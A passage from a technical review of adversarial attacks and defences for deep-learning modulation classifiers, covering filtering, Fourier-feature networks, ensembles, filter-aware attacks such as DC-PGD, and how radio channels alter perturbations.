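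On the more plausible reading, the certificate covers perturbations with at most about 1/700 of the signal's energy, and perhaps much less. The weakest attack in the accuracy tests had a budget of 0.005, above the certificate's maximum radius of 0.0032, so on this reading the guarantee would cover none of the attacks behind the gains of 18 and 19 points.

The evidence that filtering improves the certificate is also limited. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report that post-smoothing filtering certified more correct answers than adversarial training. In their conclusion, they also claim an advantage over ordinary randomized smoothing, but they don't make that comparison when discussing the certification results, where they single out ordinary smoothing as consistently better than the other models.

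### Classifiers that take frequency values as input

Another defence keeps the whole spectrum but changes the form of the classifier's input. In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020) trained networks on the Fourier transform of each recording instead of its I/Q samples. They then tested whether attacks computed on I/Q classifiers transferred to the networks trained on Fourier features.

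They used four modulations (CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK) at an SNR of 18 dB, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The attacks were L2 versions of FGSM and BIM. The attacker knew the I/Q network completely and knew nothing about the Fourier-feature network. The results for the convolutional network were:

| Attack on the I/Q network | Accuracy with I/Q samples | Accuracy with Fourier features |
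|---|---|---|
| None | 98.92% | 99.19% |
| FGSM | 23.58% | 76.81% |
| BIM | 20.56% | 73.47% |

The Fourier transform helped the convolutional network more than the others. Averaged over the range of FGSM strengths, it added 38.32 points for the convolutional network and 10.77 for a fully connected one. Sahay and colleagues describe their strongest perturbation as 2% of the signal's power, but their printed formula would give 0.04%, because it scales the perturbation's norm by the power budget instead of the square root of that budget.

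*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* extends this work by the same researchers. It uses the square root and tests whether attacks transfer in both directions between I/Q and Fourier-feature networks. It measures attack strength by the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which equals the PSR plus the SNR. At a PNR of 5 dB and an SNR of 18 dB, the perturbation has a PSR of −13 dB, or 5% of the signal's power. An FGSM attack on the I/Q network reduced that network's accuracy to 39.14%, while the matching Fourier-feature network reached 89.50%. An attack on a Fourier-feature network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers reduced its accuracy to 31.03%, while its I/Q counterpart reached 94.25%.

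The protection was less consistent on a second dataset, drawn from RadioML2018.01A. A BIM attack with a PNR of 5 dB left the Fourier-feature convolutional network with 59.89% accuracy, compared with 64.04% for the I/Q version. Sahay and colleagues conclude that the benefit may depend on the dataset.

The Fourier transform is reversible, so the classifier receives the same signal and perturbation in another form, whereas a filter removes part of its input. An attack computed from the gradient of a network trained on time samples loses strength against a network trained on Fourier features because the second network has learned different decision boundaries. An attacker who knows that the receiver uses Fourier features can backpropagate through the transform. For an L2 attack, the steepest step is the same waveform whether it is calculated from the frequency values or from the samples, because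 the transform scales all distances by the same factor.

### The ensemble receiver

Sahay and colleagues combined convolutional and convolutional-recurrent networks, some trained on I/Q samples and some on Fourier features, into an "assorted deep ensemble" that averages their confidence values. They trained each network on 30 noisy copies of every example. The attacker computed the perturbation on VT-CNN2, which wasn't part of the ensemble.

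Under a BIM attack with a PNR of 8 dB (a PSR of −10 dB), VT-CNN2 alone had an accuracy of 22.23%, compared with 90.53% for the ensemble. An ensemble of networks with the same design and input type had an accuracy of 25.94%. A network trained with added Gaussian noise reached 47.86%, and one that used a compressed representation learned by an autoencoder reached 65.33%. On the second dataset, the autoencoder method did about as well as the full ensemble.

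The uniform ensemble's weak result shows that extra networks alone are not enough. But the assorted ensemble differs from it in architecture, input type and noise training at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Fourier features contributed.

Sahay and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with an adjustable confidence level for the wrong classification. At the lowest setting, an attack on I/Q samples reduced VT-CNN2's accuracy to 16.53%, while the ensemble reached 99.67%. The highest setting was a poor test of the ensemble because VT-CNN2 still classified 94.13% of the attacked signals correctly.

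All these results assume that the attacker doesn't know the ensemble. An attacker who did could average the gradients of its networks, as Meta-SFAA does with its substitutes, but Sahay and colleagues don't test this case.

### An attacker who optimises in the frequency domain

SFAA makes the most difference to defenders who rely on a filter. The attack uses frequency numbers up to 15 on either side of the carrier, and FRS had a cut-off of 20 in its accuracy tests. If the perturbation's energy were spread evenly over the 31 in-band values, the filter would pass 94% of it. An even spread is a reasonable first approximation, because every SFAA step changes all in-band values by the same amount.

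A narrower filter, with a cut-off of 5, would pass only 35% of such a perturbation but about 69% of a QPSK signal. Filtering can still improve the signal-to-perturbation ratio because SFAA's focus band is wider than the signal's own band. But this cut-off removes parts of the signal that the classifier may need, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found low accuracy at small cut-offs when they applied the filter only during testing. The attacker could also narrow the focus band in response.

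The certificate would still hold against SFAA, but probably only for perturbations much weaker than those Zhang and colleagues used. If their examples have unit energy, an SFAA perturbation at their strength limit of 0.1 is slightly stronger than the signal, while the certificate covers perturbations of at most about −28 dB.

Optimising a perturbation in the frequency domain gives no special advantage against a classifier that uses Fourier features. SFAA computes its gradient from a network that takes I/Q samples, so its perturbation may transfer as badly as one from FGSM or BIM. To attack a Fourier-feature classifier, an attacker would need to include a Fourier-feature network among the substitute models. Meta-SFAA's 12 substitutes cover four network designs, but tests by Sahay and colleagues suggest that variety in input type matters too.

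### Defences that do not depend on a frequency gap

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to cope with perturbations instead of removing them. The version that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used as a comparison minimises

$$\tilde{L} = \gamma\, L(x, y) + (1-\gamma)\, L(x_{\text{adv}}, y),$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an attacked copy of the signal and $\gamma = 1/2$ gives both copies equal weight. Nothing in the formula requires the perturbation to be out of band, so a defender could train on SFAA examples directly. The weakness is that the network learns from particular attacks and may remain vulnerable to others.

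Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, tried to avoid this weakness by training a separate network to clean the signal. During training, they mix a clean signal $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon,$$

and the network learns to recover $x$. At the receiver, the network treats the incoming signal as such a mixture at a chosen value of $t$, and the classifier receives the cleaned version. A low $t$ removes more of the perturbation but damages the signal, while a high $t$ preserves the signal but leaves more of the perturbation. Stronger gradient-based attacks therefore call for a lower value, although the defender has to choose $t$ without knowing the attack.

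Liu and colleagues compared the method with a classifier trained on PGD examples, using the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB. The method's accuracy was 10.20% higher on clean signals and at least 20.58% higher under PGD. For attacks that the adversarial training hadn't included, the advantage was at least 39.72% at higher attack strengths. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 60% would count as 20%.

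The network may learn to limit frequencies even though the method doesn't set a limit. The training noise covers the whole spectrum, so on an oversampled signal the network can remove much of it by suppressing frequencies outside the band. This doesn't establish how well the network removes in-band perturbations, which could be tested with SFAA.

In *Adversarial Robust Modulation Recognition Guided by Attention Mechanisms*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues built a transformer that removes features with low attention weights, because they think perturbations may lie there. They report better accuracy and robustness, and effective resistance to several attacks when they add adversarial training. The defence assumes that perturbations lie in unimportant features, whereas filtering assumes that they lie at unused frequencies. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation in the signal's band may well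 disturb the important features.

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) proposes a related method that first detects an attack, then uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the classifier's answer, and finally fine-tunes the classifier on attacked examples.

In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) report the most demanding test of unfamiliar conditions. They trained classifiers on RML2016.10a and tested them on attacked signals from RML2018.01A, which has harder channel conditions, using seven modulations that the datasets share.

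Before deployment, meta-learning briefly adapts the network to one kind of attack, tests it on other examples, and changes the starting weights to improve the test result. Repeating this over many attacks should produce weights that adapt quickly to a new one. After deployment, domain adaptation uses unlabelled signals from the new environment and a few labelled ones. A second network learns to identify which dataset a signal's features came from, and training adjusts the classifier so that its features no longer reveal the dataset.

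The table gives the share of attacked signals that each version misclassified. Its last two columns show the results after adaptation with ten labelled examples per modulation.

| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Ordinary fine-tuning | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
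| Meta-learning on attacks | 53.6% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

Random guessing among seven modulations would be wrong 85.7% of the time. Meta-learning improved on ordinary adversarial training by 12 to 13 percentage points in every column, but the best version still misclassified almost 40% of signals.

Owfi and colleagues describe the test attacks as completely unseen, which overstates their novelty. They combined five attack methods with 11 substitute networks to make 55 pairs, trained on 50 and tested on the other five. Each method appears in 11 pairs, so holding out five pairs still leaves every method in the training set. The test measures how well the defence works on new pairs and a new dataset, but not against a new kind of attack.

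No published work tests these defences against SFAA. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested FRS against FGSM and PGD, and Sahay and colleagues tested their ensemble against FGSM, BIM and CW. Owfi and colleagues used FGSM, PGD, CW, a momentum-based attack and Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation. The longest list, from Liu and colleagues in October 2026, also includes DeepFool, the AutoAttack collection and NES, a black-box attack, but no attack that confines the perturbation to the signal's band.

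## Perturbations built to pass a receiver's filter

Measurements by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues show that a filter with a low cut-off removes more of an ordinary perturbation than of the signal. But an attacker who expects the filter can account for it when calculating the perturbation. Wen, Ke and colleagues did this in *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), where Eve filters every recording before classifying it.

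### What reaches the classifier

Let $x$ be the signal, $\delta$ the perturbation and $H$ the filter. Eve's classifier receives $H(x+\delta)$, so Alice has to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(\theta, H(x+\delta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

Receiver filters are normally linear, so $H(x+\delta) = Hx + H\delta$. The classifier receives the filtered signal plus the filtered perturbation. Any energy that Alice puts at frequencies the filter blocks counts towards her limit but does not affect Eve's classification.

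The best small perturbation follows from the chain rule. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the filtered signal $Hx$, adding $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g^{T}H\delta$, which equals $(H^{T}g)^{T}\delta$. For a filter that deletes some frequencies and leaves the others alone, the transpose $H^{T}$ is the same as $H$. For a filter that also delays the signal, $H^{T}$ is the same filter run backwards in time. The solution depends on how Alice limits the perturbation:

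$$\delta_{\infty} = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(H^{T}g), \qquad \delta_{2} = \epsilon\,\frac{H^{T}g}{\|H^{T}g\|_2}.$$

An L2 limit applies to the perturbation's total power, so the perturbation has no energy at the frequencies the filter removes, where it would be wasted. An L∞ limit applies to each sample, and the perturbation does have energy at those frequencies, because a waveform that stays at the limit throughout can have a stronger in-band part than a smooth one. For example, a square wave of height $\epsilon$ contains a sine wave of amplitude $1.27\epsilon$, whereas a pure sine wave under the same limit can only reach $\epsilon$.

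Wen and colleagues also print a closed-form solution,

$$\delta = -(H^{T}H + \lambda)^{-1}H^{T}\big(f_\theta(Hx) - y\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier's output and $\lambda$ sets the price of a larger perturbation. Nobody should implement it as written. It omits the classifier's gradient, so it tries to apply a filter for 1,024 samples to an output with one value per modulation. Its minus sign is also wrong for an attack, since it would bring the output closer to the true label. The algorithm they actually use doesn't depend on this formula.

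### How DC-PGD works

Dual-domain constrained PGD (DC-PGD) starts from the filtered signal, $x_0 = Hx$. In each of $N$ rounds, Alice computes the gradient of the loss, filters it, takes the sign of every value and adds a small step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big).$$

The experiments used ten rounds. Since $N$ steps of $\epsilon/N$ can't move a value further than $\epsilon$ from where it started, the method needs no projection.

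Taking the sign after filtering puts some energy back out of band, for the same reason that FGSM perturbations leak. In the experiments, the filter passed 135 kHz of the 200 kHz recorded. If the filtered gradient resembled Gaussian noise spread evenly over those 135 kHz, the arcsine law implies that about 11% of the energy would fall outside them after one step. Several steps can produce less leakage, because a value whose gradient changes sign between steps ends up between the extremes. Filtering the perturbation again after the last step would remove the leakage, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

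The attack then limits the perturbation in time using gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), which estimates which parts of an input contributed most to a classifier's answer. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature maps of a convolutional layer by weights derived from the gradient and adds them up to give a coarse heat map. Wen and colleagues stretch this map to the length of the signal and scale it to run from 0 to 1. They keep the perturbation wherever the map is at least 0.6 and set it to zero elsewhere.

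This mask also spreads energy in frequency, because the perturbation starts and stops abruptly. The effect is small unless the stretches are very short. If the energy were spread evenly over the 135 kHz band before masking, a stretch of 100 samples would put about 1% of it outside the band. Most of DC-PGD's leakage therefore probably comes from the sign operation.

Wen and colleagues introduced the mask to keep the perturbation as small as possible. It reduces the number of samples that Alice changes, but it can't reduce the total power in a comparison that holds total power equal. If the mask keeps a third of the recording, the perturbation there needs three times the power (4.8 dB more) to reach the same average over the whole recording. Wen and colleagues don't report how much of a typical recording the mask keeps.

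The algorithm starts from a filtered copy of $x$, but Wen and colleagues define the perturbation as the final signal minus the original, unfiltered $x$. The perturbation therefore includes whatever the filter removed, which is mostly noise. At an SNR of 18 dB, with noise spread evenly over the 200 kHz, the removed noise has about 0.5% of the signal's power, and the whole perturbation is allowed only 1%. If all of this noise had stayed in the perturbation, a second pass through the filter would have removed about half of the perturbation's power. The measured loss was only about 6%, so either the mask deleted most of the noise or the experiments measured the perturbation from the filtered signal.

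### The filter test

Wen and colleagues used HisarMod2019.1, a public dataset with 26 modulations, such as phase-shift keying with up to 64 phases and QAM with up to 256 points. Each example has 1,024 I/Q samples at two samples per symbol and uses one of five channel models, including three kinds of fading. They trained a ResNet18 classifier on examples with an SNR of at least 10 dB and tested the attacks at 18 dB. If the data were split evenly, the test set would contain 13,000 signals at 18 dB.

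The sampling rate was 200 kHz, so the symbol rate was 100 kHz. With the dataset's excess bandwidth of 0.35, a pulse-shaped signal occupies 135 kHz, the width of Eve's filter. This ideal filter computed the Fourier transform and deleted everything outside that range.

Every perturbation had a PSR of −20 dB, or 1% of the signal's power, about 2 dB below the noise already in the recording. The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified signals whose predicted modulation changes under attack. The comparison included FGSM, PGD, CW and MPA, the minimum-power attack. Ke, Wang and colleagues introduced MPA in *Minimum Power Adversarial Attacks in Communication Signal Modulation Classification with Deep Learning* (2022) and tested it on an RML2016 dataset.

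| Attack | Fooling rate without filter | Fooling rate with filter | Change in PSR from filtering | Perturbation power lost, relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.88% | 41.08% | −1.59 dB | 31% |
| PGD | 97.65% | 44.62% | −1.38 dB | 27% |
| CW | 97.01% | 45.26% | −1.25 dB | 25% |
| MPA | 92.55% | 44.07% | −1.47 dB | 29% |
| DC-PGD | 92.84% | 90.17% | −0.27 dB | 6% |

The change in PSR comes from a measure that Wen and colleagues call the narrowband perturbation-to-signal ratio (NB-PSR), which compares the two powers after both have passed through the filter:

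$$\text{NB-PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{H(\delta)}}{P_{H(x)}}.$$

The results appear in print without a minus sign, as 21.59 dB for FGSM and 20.27 dB for DC-PGD. A positive value would mean a perturbation more than a hundred times as strong as the signal, so the correct values are −21.59 and −20.27 dB.

Wen and colleagues treat a higher NB-PSR at the same PSR as a sign of better concealment, because more of the perturbation gets past the filter. This is a narrow sense of concealment, since NB-PSR measures how strong the perturbation is after filtering. It would also rise if Alice made the whole perturbation stronger and easier to notice.

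Energy spread evenly over 200 kHz would lose 32.5% in this filter, close to the 31% that FGSM's perturbations lose. The description of FGSM as uniform across the spectrum therefore fits these signals, but not the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues measured at eight samples per symbol.

### Why a small loss of power had such a large effect

The filter removed less than a third of the FGSM perturbations' power but cut their fooling rate by more than half. Part of the explanation may be that many perturbations push a signal only just past a decision boundary, so a slight weakening returns it to the right class. Wen and colleagues could have checked this by making the FGSM perturbations 1.6 dB weaker, without the filter, and counting how many still fooled the classifier, but they report results at only one strength.

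After filtering, DC-PGD's perturbation was only 1.1 dB stronger than PGD's, which is 29% more power, yet it fooled the classifier twice as often. This suggests that the strength PGD's perturbation lost in filtering only partly explains its lower success rate.

The out-of-band part of the perturbation may have contributed more to fooling the classifier than its share of the power would suggest. If the noise is spread evenly, the noise outside the signal's band has about 0.5% of the signal's power. FGSM adds roughly 0.3% there, a large change to a nearly empty region, and 0.7% in band. A classifier that had learned anything from that region would be easy to mislead by adding energy to it. But if this classifier had been much more sensitive outside the band than inside, FGSM should have put clearly more than a third of its energy outside, and it didn't.

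It seems at least as likely that the cause is a mismatch between the signal the attacker modelled and the one Eve's classifier received. PGD computes each gradient at a point that includes the out-of-band energy from all its earlier steps, and the filter then removes that energy. The remaining in-band perturbation may suit a signal that the classifier never receives. DC-PGD starts from the filtered signal and stays close to the band, so its gradients describe the classifier's behaviour near the real input. This explanation fits FGSM less well because FGSM takes only one step, although its gradient also comes from the unfiltered signal.

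The classifier's training adds to the uncertainty. Wen and colleagues describe training it on the dataset's signals and don't mention filtering them first. If Eve filters everything she receives, she would have good reason to train on filtered signals, and the resulting network would have different weak points.

The fooling rates with the filter include any errors that the filter causes on its own. The paper doesn't report results for clean, filtered signals, which would show how many errors those are. FGSM's 41.08% is a rough upper limit, since the filter alone is unlikely to cause more errors than the filter and an attack together. The perturbation must therefore cause most of DC-PGD's 90.17% fooling rate.

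The test provides good evidence for designing attacks around the filter, but little evidence that DC-PGD is the best way to do so. None of the four competing attacks accounted for the filter. A fairer comparison would be PGD with an L2 limit and the filter included in the gradient, which would leak nothing into blocked frequencies. Wen and colleagues also don't test their frequency constraint without the time mask, so the mask may have raised the fooling rate, lowered it or made no difference. Without a filter, DC-PGD was 4.8 percentage points behind PGD, and either constraint could explain the gap.

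### Other filters

Wen and colleagues also passed DC-PGD signals through three common filter designs and tried two greater widths. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Filter width | Fourier transform | Butterworth | Chebyshev I | Chebyshev II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 kHz | 90.17% | 88.25% | 89.73% | 88.11% |
| 145 kHz | 89.55% | 89.18% | 87.90% | 88.92% |
| 155 kHz | 90.02% | 88.89% | 88.29% | 88.38% |

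The results differ by at most 2.3 points and follow no clear pattern with width. This is expected, because a perturbation that fits within 135 kHz also fits within 155 kHz. Wen and colleagues conclude that DC-PGD works whether or not the filter matches the signal's bandwidth, but they tested only filters at least as wide as the signal.

The different filter designs are a better test because they can distort the signal in ways a Fourier filter does not. A Fourier filter has a sharp edge and causes no delay, while Butterworth and Chebyshev filters, as normally implemented, delay different frequencies by different amounts, which changes the waveform's shape. Flowers and colleagues had found that a delay of half a symbol noticeably weakened FGSM. DC-PGD could have weakened here too, but its fooling rate stayed near 88% or above. However, the lack of a clean baseline matters more in this case,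 because the distortion may cause the classifier to make errors even without Alice's perturbation.

A narrower filter at Eve's receiver would make the attack harder for Alice. Alice needs the whole band so that Bob can decode the message, but Eve only has to recognise the modulation. If Eve cut the filter to 100 kHz, the symbol rate, she would lose about 6% of the signal power with root-raised-cosine pulses, but 26% of the power of a perturbation spread evenly over 135 kHz. The signal-to-perturbation ratio would rise by about 1 dB. Alice could respond by designing the perturbation for the narrower filter if she guessed the width Eve chose.

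### What Alice has to know

Wen and colleagues assume that Alice can infer Eve's filter, which is partly reasonable. Alice chose her signal's bandwidth, so she knows the narrowest filter that leaves the signal intact, and a perturbation designed for that filter will pass through any wider one.

A much stronger assumption is that Alice knows Eve's classifier. DC-PGD takes both its gradient and its heat map from the target network, and the paper leaves the black-box case to future work. SFAA, which also stays in band, lost much of its effect when Zhang and colleagues computed it on one network and tested it on another. DC-PGD may transfer even less well, because its time mask depends on which parts of a signal are important to one particular network.

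Alice would also have to know where each of Eve's recordings begins. The heat map covers one stretch of 1,024 samples, and a network that receives a stretch starting 300 samples later might respond to different parts of the signal. Wen and colleagues computed and tested each perturbation on the same stretch, but Alice couldn't ensure that match if Eve started recording at a random moment.

Wen and colleagues describe a transmitter protecting its own signal, but they add the perturbation to dataset signals that have already been faded, so this is a receiver-side attack. They leave the effect of fading on the perturbation for later work.

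### Penalties and finished perturbations

An attacker can also keep a perturbation in band without modelling a specific filter, as DelVecchio and colleagues did with their spectral penalty. The drop of about 50 points for the four unfiltered attacks in Wen and colleagues' test bears out their warning about filters. Their network learns by minimising a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{comm}} + \gamma L_{\text{spec}},$$

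whose terms stand for evading Eve, protecting Bob's reception and matching the signal's spectrum. In one comparison, the weights were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

The spectral term penalizes out-of-band energy but doesn't prohibit it. If such energy helps enough with the other two goals, the network will still produce it, and the result may depend on frequencies that Eve's filter removes. DC-PGD ignores any benefit from those frequencies when it computes a step. The penalty, however, requires no guess about Eve's filter. Once trained, the network also produces each altered signal in a single pass, although DelVecchio and colleagues had to train a separate network for every modulation.

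*Universal Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification DNNs Under Frequency and Data Constraints* (2023) presents UAP-FD, which limits the frequencies of a single perturbation that works on many signals. UAP-FD builds this perturbation by combining ones made for individual signals. Combining them directly causes what the paper calls neutralisation, in which one perturbation raises a sample, another lowers it, and the changes cancel. UAP-FD therefore filters the individual perturbations first, using an algorithm that visualises what the network has learned to represent. DC-PGD uses its heat map similarly, but to confine the perturbation in time.

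UAP-FD then decomposes the combined perturbation and rebuilds it without the high-frequency components. This is meant to make the perturbation less perceptible, and surviving a filter would be a side benefit. DC-PGD filters the gradient in every round, so later steps can compensate in band for what the filter removed. UAP-FD removes high frequencies only after the perturbation is complete, much as Eve's filter does to FGSM, so whatever those frequencies contributed is lost. A universal perturbation may lose less, because combining many perturbations tends to remove fine details that suit only one signal.

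UAP-FD reduced a classifier's accuracy from 83% to 9% on a public dataset, and its fooling rate was 40% higher than an existing universal attack's. It still worked when the perturbation was shifted in time, so the attacker doesn't need to know when Eve starts recording. It can also generate stand-in signals, so an attacker without the target network or any of its data can still compute a perturbation. On real signals captured after transmission, it reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 12.5%.

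These results don't establish whether UAP-FD or DC-PGD would do better against a filter, because they come from different data and different classifiers. Two other frequency-limited attacks would also belong in such a comparison, and Wen and colleagues didn't test DC-PGD against either of them. Ke, Wang and Huang, three of DC-PGD's four designers, published a frequency-selective attack in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2024) proposed an iterative attack in *Frequency-Constrained Iterative Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*.

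## What the radio channel does to a perturbation

DC-PGD, like most attacks tested on public datasets, is a receiver-side attack. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), an early paper on hiding a signal's modulation, calls such attacks "idealized yet impractical". A perturbation that travels by radio arrives weaker, rotated and mixed with delayed copies of itself. These changes can stop it from fooling the classifier, but they hardly affect how well it stays in band.

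### Attenuation, phase and delay

The simplest channel has a single path and multiplies every sample by the same complex number, $h = a e^{j\varphi}$. The factor $a$ is the attenuation, the loss of strength caused by distance and obstacles. The angle $\varphi$, the phase rotation, turns every point in the I/Q plane by the same amount and depends on the exact length of the path. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so lengthening the path by about 6 cm reverses the sign of every sample.

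Walls, vehicles and the ground reflect radio waves, so the receiver usually picks up several copies of a signal, each with its own strength, phase and delay. *Hacking the Waveform* (2020) describes such a multipath channel as a filter that stays constant for a short time:

$$r[n] = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} h_k\, x[n-k] + w[n].$$

Each of the $M$ complex numbers $h_k$, called taps, gives the strength and phase of the copy that arrives $k$ samples late, and $w$ is noise. The copies reinforce or cancel each other depending on their relative phases. When something moves, those phases change and the signal's strength varies, an effect called multipath fading.

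In a Rayleigh channel, many reflections add up and none dominates. The I and Q parts of the gain then behave like independent Gaussian noise, and every phase is equally likely. A Rician channel also has one dominant path, usually the direct line of sight. The K-factor is the power of that path divided by the power of the reflections. When the K-factor is high, the phase stays close to that of the dominant path.

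A timing offset is the difference between a waveform's actual arrival time and the one the attacker planned. At eight million samples per second, radio waves travel 37.5 m between samples. An extra 150 m of path therefore delays a perturbation by four samples, or half a symbol.

### What a phase rotation does to an attack

Suppose an attacker knows the gradient $g$ of the loss at the signal the classifier receives, written as complex values. Under an L2 limit of $\epsilon$, the best small perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. If it passes through a one-path channel while the signal stays as it was, the loss changes by about

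$$\Delta L \approx \mathrm{Re}\sum_n g^*[n]\, h\, \delta[n] = a\,\epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. Without rotation, the perturbation has its full effect apart from the attenuation. At 90 degrees it has no first-order effect. At 180 degrees the loss falls by as much as it should have risen, so the classifier becomes more confident of the right answer. If all phases are equally likely, the cosine averages zero, and so does the first-order effect.

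The attack can still succeed at some phases. If a perturbation is twice as strong as it needs to be at the ideal phase, it works whenever $\cos\varphi$ exceeds one half, which is true for a third of all phases. More power widens this range, but to first order never beyond half of all phases. The first-order formula no longer holds for a very strong perturbation, which can disrupt the classifier at any phase, as ordinary interference does.

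### One channel or two

The word "channel" covers two different situations. Let $h_A$ be the channel from Alice to the classifier and $h_B$ the channel from another device. If Alice adds the perturbation herself, the classifier receives

$$r = h_A \circledast (x+\delta) + w,$$

where $\circledast$ denotes convolution, the filtering operation above. If the other device transmits the perturbation, the classifier receives

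$$r = h_A \circledast x + h_B \circledast \delta + w.$$

In the first case, a single path rotates the signal and the perturbation together. If the classifier gives the same output for a signal and its rotated copy, its gradient rotates too, and the perturbation stays aligned with it. Training on signals with random phases encourages this behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Attenuation leaves the PSR unchanged but brings both signal and perturbation closer to the noise level. Multipath, however, reshapes Alice's signal in a way she can't predict, so the gradient she computed may no longer fit the received signal.

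In the second case, the perturbation rotates relative to the signal, and the cosine in the formula applies in full. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a third party can't control this phase, because controlling it would probably require tight coordination with the communicating devices. Even a correct estimate of the phase would soon be out of date. If the attacker's oscillator differs from Alice's by one part in a million at 2.4 GHz, the relative phase turns 2,400 times a second. A perturbation that starts out perfectly aligned with the gradient opposes it after about 0.2 milliseconds, the length of 13 recordings of 128 samples at 8 MHz.

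The third party also has to line up its perturbation in time. Keeping the perturbation in band helps because a slowly varying waveform resembles a slightly shifted copy of itself. If a perturbation matches the gradient and spreads its energy evenly over SFAA's 31 in-band values, a delay of one sample leaves 91% of its first-order effect, two samples leave 66%, and four leave 3%. If its energy covered the whole spectrum evenly, a delay of one sample would remove that effect. The in-band advantage is gone at a delay of half a symbol, where Flowers and colleagues saw FGSM weaken.

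The other device may be an ally of Alice. *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"* (2020) uses a cooperative jammer, which transmits a perturbation so that an eavesdropper's classifier misses an ongoing transmission. The paper limits the jammer's power to protect the intended receiver. *Adversarial Machine Learning for NextG Covert Communications Using Multiple Antennas* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2022) gives such a jammer several antennas. An ally can agree on timing with Alice, but neither can easily measure the channel to an eavesdropper that never transmits.

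### Why the energy stays in band

By the convolution theorem, filtering a waveform multiplies its spectrum, one frequency at a time. If $D[k]$ is the perturbation's spectrum and $H[k]$ is the Fourier transform of the channel's taps, the received perturbation has the spectrum

$$D_{\text{received}}[k] = H[k]\, D[k].$$

A fixed multipath channel can change the strength and phase of each frequency component, but it can't move energy from one frequency to another. If $D[k]$ is zero out of band, it is still zero there after the channel.

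For example, suppose two equally strong copies of a signal arrive one microsecond apart, with the same phase at the carrier frequency. They add at the carrier, which doubles the amplitude there, and cancel 500 kHz above and below it. A perturbation with energy both at the carrier and 500 kHz away from it loses part of its spectrum, and its waveform changes considerably, but nothing appears outside its band.

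With the discrete Fourier transform, the formula is exact only for circular convolution, where the end of a block wraps around to its beginning. OFDM transmitters create this wraparound by copying the end of each block to its front. Eve instead cuts her recording from a longer transmission. The theorem still holds for the spectrum of the whole waveform, and only the cut spreads a little of the perturbation's energy across frequencies, as it does with the signal's.

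The channel can change the share of a perturbation's energy that is out of band if that share isn't already zero. SFAA's perturbations had about 1.7% of their energy out of band because of clipping. A channel whose power gain was twice as high out of band as in band would raise this to 3.3%.

When Alice adds the perturbation herself, the channel multiplies signal and perturbation by the same $H[k]$, so their ratio at each frequency doesn't change and a filter can't separate them any better than before. If they travel through separate channels, the signal may fade at a frequency where the perturbation doesn't, which makes the perturbation easier to see there.

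Movement shifts frequencies only slightly. A receiver travelling at 30 m/s shifts a 2.4 GHz signal by at most 240 Hz, while neighbouring values of the 128-sample transform are 62.5 kHz apart. An overloaded amplifier is a more serious problem because, like clipping, it distorts the waveform and creates new frequencies.

### Attacks designed for a known channel

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) and the longer *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), both by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, study an attacker that transmits through its own channel. The attacks target VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. The papers first assume that the attacker knows the network, the signal as it reaches the receiver, and the exact channel from the attacker to the receiver.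 The attacker also transmits in perfect synchronization with the signal.

Their model gives sample $j$ of the perturbation its own channel gain $h_j$. Let $d_j$ be the perturbation that the attacker wants the classifier to receive, computed as if there were no channel. Kim and colleagues compare three ways to choose the transmitted perturbation $\delta_j$:

$$\delta_j^{\text{inv}} \propto \frac{d_j}{h_j}, \qquad \delta_j^{\text{MMSE}} = \frac{\gamma\, h_j^*\, d_j}{|h_j|^2 + \lambda}, \qquad \delta_j^{\text{MRPP}} \propto h_j^*\, d_j.$$

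Channel inversion divides by the gain, so the received perturbation has exactly the planned shape. The minimum mean square error (MMSE) attack brings the received perturbation as close as possible to a scaled version of the planned perturbation, within a power limit that determines $\lambda$. The maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack multiplies by the conjugate of the gain, which corrects the phase but puts more energy into the samples that the channel passes well. The MMSE attack becomes channel inversion when $\lambda$ is zero and approaches MRPP when $\lambda$ is large.

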